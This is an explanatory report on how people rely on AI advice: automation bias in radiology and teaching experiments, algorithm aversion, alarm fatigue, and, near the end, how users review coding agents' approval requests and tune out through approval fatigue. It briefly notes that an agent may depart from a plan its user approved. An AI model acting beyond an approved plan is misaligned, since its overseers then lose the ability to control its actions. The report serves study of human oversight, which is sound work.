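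In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. A worker could accept the AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or reject it and neither gain nor lose money. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

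After 75 of the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, for example only small blue squares, and their results improved. For others, the updated AI began to misjudge objects it had previously judged correctly. These workers did worse than people whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when it failed.

Outdated knowledge of where an AI fails can cost a worker most of her pay. A worker who knows exactly where the old AI fails accepts 80 of every 100 answers and earns 320 cents. If the update moves all the errors to other objects and she carries on as before, she still accepts 80 answers, but 15 of them are now wrong. She gains 260 cents and loses 240, which leaves her with 20, even though the AI has improved by five points.

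Bansal and colleagues propose measuring this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. The researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The updated models were always better at separating cases with the outcome from cases without it, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. A commercial product trained on millions of examples would probably change less between versions.

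Developers can reduce the problem by adding a training penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. In these tests, a small penalty made updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a large one limited the new model's accuracy. The alternative is to retrain users, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that experts will take a course every time a developer changes the software.

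An update can also leave users too suspicious. When the four health systems switched to Epic's second sepsis model, they didn't change how staff received and handled alarms. A larger share of the new alarms were right, but a nurse who had learned from the first version that nearly every alarm was false had no obvious reason to take them more seriously. Wong and colleagues didn't measure how staff responded, so whether staff were too suspicious of the new alarms is unknown.

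## Over-reliance: accepting advice that is wrong

A person who over-relies on an AI system may act on a false output, for example by treating a patient for a disease he doesn't have. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The person may also miss something because the system missed it, which is an error of omission. Automation bias includes both. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in medicine, where many of the newer experiments take place (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

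### Acting on errors and overlooking them

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks. Some of the marks pointed to harmless variations in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The additional false positives were errors of commission. Very experienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With only nine readers in all, each group was very small.

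Errors of omission are harder to guard against because there is nothing on the screen to question. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of error with ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial system that marks suspicious regions. Lunit's errors were real, but the researchers had chosen cases to include many of them. Lunit had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 normal examinations.

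On the cancers that Lunit missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or four or five more missed cancers out of 14. But readers did better with AI on the normal examinations that Lunit had wrongly marked, where the median share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

The readers may have become more willing to call any image normal by the second round, which would raise one figure and lower the other. Everyone did the unaided round first, so the design can't rule this out, but the eye-tracking data are some evidence against it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that on the cancers Lunit missed, readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second than before (0.44 instead of 0.47), while their gaze didn't change when its suggestions were correct.

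The marks that AI software puts on a scan also draw attention away from the unmarked areas. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a Dutch-led study in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the software flags the right places.

Taib's team suggests that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But readers take longer when the system marks more regions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

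### Why people accept wrong advice

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was lenient. In each group, the researchers told some teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

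The teachers only had to count the correct answers, yet their marks were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair one. If they had all kept the suggested 5, the gap would have been 3 points. They corrected about half of the error when the suggestion was too harsh and somewhat less when it was too lenient. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from ordinary marking habits, such as reluctance to give a student 2 out of 10.

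The AI label made a difference only when the suggested mark was too harsh. In those cases the average gap was 1.38 points with a colleague's mark and 1.58 with an AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, which the paper reports as a 22% increase. For lenient marks the difference was not significant, although the estimate is imprecise (from 0.63 points smaller to 0.41 larger). The label therefore mattered less than starting from a wrong mark.

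Anchoring should be weaker if people commit to an answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants, in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites similar findings on medical images, where computer marks did more harm when they appeared with the image than after the clinician's initial decision. But answering first does not always prevent over-reliance, since many participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment gave a correct answer and then abandoned it.

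People also accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, as the maze experiments showed. Omissions take the most effort to check for. To find what the software missed, a radiologist has to search the whole image herself, and if she does that every time, the software saves her little work.

Readers of medical images also miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer, and only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer, according to the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). People presumably miss more of an AI's errors too when those errors are rare, because someone who has approved hundreds of correct outputs has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The radiologist Paola Clauser, in an editorial quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook a change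 after a software update.

Some people fail to notice even fairly frequent errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, about 18% of participants who had received no warning reported no errors in an AI's biased advice. Participants who accepted the advice more freely, and so made more mistakes, tended to rate it as more helpful. User satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of whether a system's advice is good.

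There is weaker evidence for shifted responsibility, the idea that a person checks less carefully if she feels that the system, or whoever approved it, will answer for the result. In the teachers' experiment, ratings of the grader's responsibility statistically accounted for 47% of the extra deference to harsh AI marks, and ratings of its ability accounted for 73%. The two shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Megalokonomou explains the larger figure in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

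That account does not fit well with another result in the same paper, that teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the human colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient. They gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Doctors, meanwhile, have no clear legal way to pass on responsibility. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for disregarding a right one.

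### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

Following an AI's advice can be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong, as Fok and Weld argued. It is harder to defend if the person had evidence against the advice that she could have used at the time. The Greek teachers had such evidence, because the list in front of them gave the answer. In many real cases the evidence is less clear.

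In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative because both groups responded identically to the drug.

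In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked, and 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. In the second, with 118 different physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

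| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

It was partly reasonable for the physicians to keep believing the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, a real difference of 20 percentage points in recovery could easily go undetected, so similar recovery rates were only weak evidence that the AI was wrong. Vinas and colleagues add that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that because the disease was invented, the participants had no medical knowledge of it against which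 to check the label.

Believing that the useless drug worked is harder to excuse. The average physician in the second experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and comparing the two groups would have clearly revealed an effect anywhere near the reported size. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were almost the same for the useless drug as for the working one, and both were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better without considering how many would have recovered anyway, which is a common mistake in judging treatments, with or without AI.

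Neither experiment had a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human, so they can't show that the AI made the physicians more credulous. An earlier version gave similar results with anonymous internet users who weren't told that the classification came from an AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Much of what looks like automation bias may be how people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

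### Experience, training and deference

The best-known experiment on the effect of experience is by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories that determine a patient's next steps. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table uses the figures that Sánchez reports and the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

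| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got most of those cases wrong. The columns compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so they don't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided. The study of skin diagnosis also found that clinical experience helped. When a wrong diagnosis came with a fluent explanation, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while practising physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did.

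Training in how AI works may not offer the same protection. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

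Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The course did not fully protect physicians against wrong advice, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show how the physicians given altered advice would have scored on their own.

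A little knowledge of AI may even make people defer to it more. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience.

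People with the least background had a 20% chance of switching their answers after AI advice. The chance was 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Their measure counts every switch the same, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it captures deference in general. The low percentages also understate how often people switched when the advice disagreed with them. The advice was right at random half the time, so it matched the participant's first answer in about half the rounds and gave them no reason to switch. If nearly all the switching happened in the other half, people changed their minds in roughly 40–50% of disagreements. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents were at the expert end of the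 scale, with full marks on both quiz questions.

Many of those switches were reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who does little better than chance has good reason to follow an algorithm described as having undergone "extensive testing and training". When both advisers came with that description, participants followed the analyst more often than the algorithm. They followed the algorithm more often when both were still in testing.

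Newer evidence suggests that many people know some things about AI but overestimate how well they understand it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that, in a 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, 82% of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but they judged only 49% of statements about it correctly. People who used AI less did about as well. The survey didn't measure whether daily users follow bad advice more often.

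In the teachers' experiment, the extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Vinas and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their first experiment and found none, so attitudes may matter only in some tasks.

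### How far the laboratory figures apply in practice

Most of these experiments used invented or altered advice, with error rates far above those of most working systems. A higher error rate makes the average loss look larger. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half the recommendations were wrong and the average score fell by 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. With the same loss per error, a system that was wrong in one case out of 50 would lower the average score by about half a point.

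People may accept a smaller share of a system's errors when it is often wrong, because frequent mistakes make them more cautious. If a system is rarely wrong, they could accept a larger share of its errors than they do in the laboratory. The available experiments can't settle this, since testing rare errors requires thousands of decisions per participant or a great many participants.

Simulated advice adds a further uncertainty because researchers can put errors anywhere, including in cases that people would easily get right alone, while a real system may fail on cases that people also find hard. For example, readers without AI cleared only 21% of the normal mammograms that Lunit falsely marked, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much further. Results also vary between simulations. In a Milan study, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according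 to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, well below the rate that Dratsch's figures imply.

Participants in an experiment may also be less careful than they are at work because they know that no patient will suffer. But over-reliance does occur in real care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

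*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from practice. In this trial, researchers compared notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who didn't. Software could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers conclude that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. However, the test would not reveal an occasional wrong suggestion that a doctor accepted, and the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

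In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because the software missed them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

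This is compatible with the large drop that Taib and colleagues found, because their figure covers only cancers that the software had missed. Suppose a system misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on those. The readers then miss about three more cancers. If the system's marks raise their sensitivity by four points on the other 90, they find nearly four more. Overall, they detect slightly more cancers, even though some women miss an early diagnosis because of automation bias.

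### What happens as errors become rarer

Better systems make fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of those that remain. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 decisions, in which a person reviews every output.

| | 10% of outputs wrong, half caught | 1% of outputs wrong, a fifth caught |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 500 | 20 |
| Errors left | 500 | 80 |
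| Outputs reviewed per error caught | 20 | 500 |

The reviewer has become much worse at catching errors, yet far fewer get through. Even if she caught none, only 100 would get through. Over-reliance can therefore increase while harm decreases, so a falling correction rate is not by itself a reason to prefer the older system.

The benefit can disappear if people use the better system more often or for more serious decisions. Since 500 is 6.25 times 80, the total harm returns to its old level if people make 6.25 times as many decisions with the system, or if each remaining error causes 6.25 times as much harm. The two effects multiply, so a 2.5-fold increase in each is enough. AI agents could increase the number of decisions, because a single task may contain many judgement calls that the user leaves unchanged.

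The reviewer's salary also becomes harder to justify, because she now reads 500 outputs for each error she finds. Her habits have meanwhile adapted to a system that is nearly always right. If an update or a move to a new site raised the error rate back to 10% and she still caught only a fifth of the errors, 800 would get through, compared with 500 under the old system.

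## Under-reliance: rejecting advice that is right

Under-reliance does more harm as AI systems improve, because more of their advice is right. It is also hard to spot afterwards, since when a doctor overrules correct advice, the resulting error looks like an ordinary human mistake.

### Algorithm aversion

People often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and forecast how each applicant had ranked among classmates, using test scores, work experience and other details. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

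Before the main task, the researchers randomly assigned people to see how 15 of their own forecasts turned out, how 15 of the model's did, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. Choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, but people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

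The same thing happened in all four studies that varied what people saw. In two of them, on airline passenger numbers, people's errors were about twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both forecasters' results, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen its results, though in one study the difference could be due to chance.

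Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Among people in the first study who saw both sets of results, the model's forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentiles, which may have surprised anyone who had heard that "thoughtful analysts" built it. Their mistake was to switch to their own forecasts, which were off by 27. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

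It can also be right to stop using a machine that makes mistakes. In the trivia tournament described earlier, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it answering for them. One team did so right after its AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about Christ. When answering for their teams, the AI players were wrong 29.4% of the time and the humans 20.0%. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams.

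Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and among people with forecasting experience.

These results are compatible with Dietvorst's. In his first study, people who had seen no results had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70 on a five-point scale). People were also more likely to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant than when it was themselves, although this compares separate studies. People often seem to favour an algorithm until they see it fail, and seem less willing to choose it over their own judgement than over a stranger's.

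Feedback probably affects reliance too. Dietvorst's participants learned the true result after every practice forecast. The doctors and students in the heart-sound experiment got no feedback, and most of them kept trusting an AI that had stopped working. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

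### Alarm fatigue

People also learn to ignore a system that raises many false alarms, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Imagine a disease that affects 1% of patients, and an alarm that sounds for 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them set off the alarm. But so do 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are true, or about one in twelve. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

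share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Here the share of alarms that are true is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. At that rate, the first twelve alarms would all be false for about a third of nurses. Those nurses would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too, but no way of knowing which one will be true.

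The alarm is still informative. A patient who sets it off has an 8.3% chance of having the disease, compared with 0.1% for one who doesn't. If each check takes five minutes, finding one sick patient takes about an hour. That is worthwhile if the disease is sepsis, but a nurse with several such alarms to answer may not have the time.

Greater sensitivity would hardly change how often alarms are true. If the alarm caught every case, the share of true alarms would rise only to 9.2%, whereas a specificity of 99% would raise it to 48%. In practice, developers often gain sensitivity by accepting more false alarms. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes a study of 357 patients in which an AI stethoscope detected 92% of significant heart valve disease, compared with 46% for an ordinary one. Its specificity was 87%, compared with 96%. With only 13 cases, this implies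 that about one in five of the AI stethoscope's alarms was true, compared with nearly one in three for the ordinary one, so a doctor using the AI device would meet false alarms more often.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

A person can consider advice and still give it the wrong weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the image alone, or with a 2019 AI image classifier's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

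The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did move their own probability estimates towards the AI's. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the prediction as independent of that reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

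An invented example shows how the errors interact. A patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by six, and the AI's prediction on its own would also multiply them by six. If the AI has detected something she missed, the odds should rise to 36 to 9, a probability of 80%. If it has responded to the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the odds should stay at 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. In the right-hand column, she gives the AI's evidence half weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of six instead of six.

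| | Correct probability | Treats the AI as independent, full weight | Treats the AI as independent, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found something new | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| AI saw the same shadow | 40% | 80% | 62% |

A radiologist who makes both errors relies on the AI too little when she underweights its advice and too much when she counts the same evidence twice. Telling her to trust it more would help with the first error but make the second worse. According to the researchers' analysis, underweighting alone would still leave people better off with the AI than without it, but double-counting can leave them worse off. Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues favour giving most cases to either the radiologist or the AI, which a later section discusses.

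### What the AI should disclose

If people misuse an AI's predictions, a designer might show them less of what the AI predicts. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this idea on a fact-checking task in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with help from GPT-4o, which gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true. Unlike GPT-4o, participants could search the web.

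They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). But they did much better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. When it gave a probability of 50%, they were right on 62% of statements. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

The researchers traced this under-reliance almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in what they had found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's probability. The researchers in the radiologist study instead attributed under-reliance to radiologists giving the AI too little weight, so the same behaviour may need different remedies in different settings.

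To find the best way to present the AI's probability, the researchers plotted people's accuracy against the probability they saw. Merging two probabilities into one vaguer message helps only if people do better when shown the average of the two than they do, on average, when shown each separately. The curve was convex, so vaguer messages could not help. A second experiment gave similar results. Showing the exact probability raised accuracy by 3.5 points over showing none, and a simpler display with three levels worked just as well.

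One reason to hide an AI's confidence is that people may stop making an effort when they see it. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. In this experiment, seeing the AI's confidence helped more than the lost effort hurt. The paper cites work by Dell'Acqua in which the lost effort mattered more, and people did better with a less precise AI.

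### Physicians and language models

Toma and Yusupov (2026) note in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in some randomised tests. In the best-known example, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it.

The trial can't separate under-reliance from poor use of the tool. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case, but the physicians had to decide what to ask it, so some may never have seen the answer it would have given from the full case. Many people still took the result as proof that doctors reject good advice.

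The later trials covered above gave mixed results. GPT-4 alone also beat every assisted group of American radiologists, but in the trial with 70 clinicians the AI's lead was not statistically significant. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the chest X-ray study, says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### The AI stethoscope that doctors stopped using

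Under-reliance can also mean not using a tool at all. The TRICORDER trial offered British family doctors an AI stethoscope that checks for heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. Researchers randomly assigned 96 practices to receive it and 109 to continue usual care. Together, the practices had about 1.5 million registered patients. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let doctors use the device at their own discretion.

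After a year, practices with the device had not detected more heart failure than the other practices; their detection rate was 0.94 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Doctors had examined 12,725 patients with it, fewer than 2% of those registered at their practices. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that by then 70% of these practices had stopped using the device or rarely used it. One of the researchers, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, explains that in some practices it added steps and worked poorly with the electronic records. False alarms may also have contributed to the low use, since two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it.

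The doctors may not have been wrong to stop using the device. Patients examined with it were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients at other practices. The trial team takes this as evidence that the device works when doctors use it, but the comparison wasn't randomised. Doctors have more reason to use the device when they already suspect heart failure, so the patients they examine with it may be more likely to have the disease. The researchers tried to allow for this by matching patients. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that the result depends on how well the matching worked, and that the researchers could include only about half of the examined patients.

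### Selective adherence

People may follow advice when it fits what they already believe and reject it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called this selective adherence in 2023. In one of their Dutch experiments, participants followed a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this pattern among civil servants they studied shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

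Selective adherence removes much of the value of advice, because advice can correct a mistake only if it contradicts the person making it. In the trivia tournament, each team had two AI teammates. When one repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and strong teams were especially prone to it. Some of these refusals to switch were sensible, however, because agreement between the team and one AI is evidence for their answer if the team and both AIs are about equally reliable.

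*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found instead that people hardly changed their estimates when an AI confirmed a firm belief, and changed them most when it contradicted one. The 377 participants each judged 160 photographs of faces. For each face, they estimated the chance that the person was over 21, then revised the estimate after the AI said "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21".

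So people don't simply ignore advice they disagree with, but even a large change in belief may not change their decision. If someone's estimate of the chance that a person is at least 21 rises from 5% to 30%, she will still say that the person is under 21.

The results also raise a doubt about the radiologist study, whose conclusions about what radiologists do wrong may depend partly on the formula Agarwal's team used to separate the two errors. That kind of formula predicts only small changes when people start out nearly certain, and it fitted the age estimates less well than two alternatives. However, guessing ages from a one-line recommendation is very different from reading X-rays.

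### When rejecting good advice is reasonable

A person may have good reasons to reject advice that later proves right. She may have information the AI lacks, such as the clinical history that helped the radiologists. Following the advice may also take more time than it is worth, as some of the family doctors may have concluded.

The two kinds of error may also have unequal costs. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm should act when

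p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

where p is the probability that the disease is present. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, she should act whenever p is above 5%. When an AI says "no disease" because it puts the chance at 8%, a doctor who orders a scan anyway is right to do so. Yet in 92% of such cases the patient is healthy, and a researcher who compares only her decision with the AI's label will record under-reliance.

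Liability is a weaker defence of rejecting a machine's advice, because it isn't obvious that the law favours rejection. A doctor may fear that a court will blame her more for following the machine than for trusting her own judgement, in which case rejecting its advice could protect her even if it harms her patients. But as Sánchez noted, she may be liable either way.

None of these reasons explains the main laboratory findings. Dietvorst's participants had the same information as the model, faced no lawsuits and lost money by choosing their own forecasts over the model's. The radiologists did have information the AI lacked, but on some cases the AI's advice made them less accurate, which should not happen to someone who combines evidence correctly. Nor can this be because some errors do more harm than others, since the radiologists' stated probabilities got worse, and a probability should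 not depend on the consequences of being wrong.

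## Reviewing the work of AI agents, and the loss of skill over time

In most of the experiments so far, a person received one piece of advice and made one decision. An AI agent instead does the whole task, and the person reviews the result. The agent has made dozens of small choices that the reviewer may not know about, such as which records to leave out of an analysis or how a program should handle a blank entry. The result may run to thousands of lines, and the agent may have stopped many times to ask for permission.

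Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that reviewing an agent's work gives the user several jobs at once. She has to authorise actions, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee the consequences, all while trying to get her own work done. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, commands and written reasoning faster than she can read them.

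### How often people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents commonly ask for approval before they run a command or edit a file. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests. We can't tell from this rate alone how carefully they review them. If 93% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93%, but so would someone who clicked "yes" without reading and "no" now and then. To tell the two apart, we would need the approval rate for harmful requests alone.

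Still, users are unlikely to read approval requests carefully when they are frequent. Suppose a task produces 60 requests and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take 20 minutes. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user would see a harmful one about once every 17 tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

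Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, an arrangement that Bainbridge considered hard on people.

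The same research also covered agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, 73% of these agents' actions appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring about the typical action. The 73% figure is harder to interpret, because the human in the loop may read every request or may only have the option to do so.

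Anthropic also offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan before the agent starts. The user makes one larger decision instead of dozens of small ones, at the level where, in Anthropic's experience, users most want to exercise judgement. But an agent may depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

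### The Anthropic trial: an agent that takes sides

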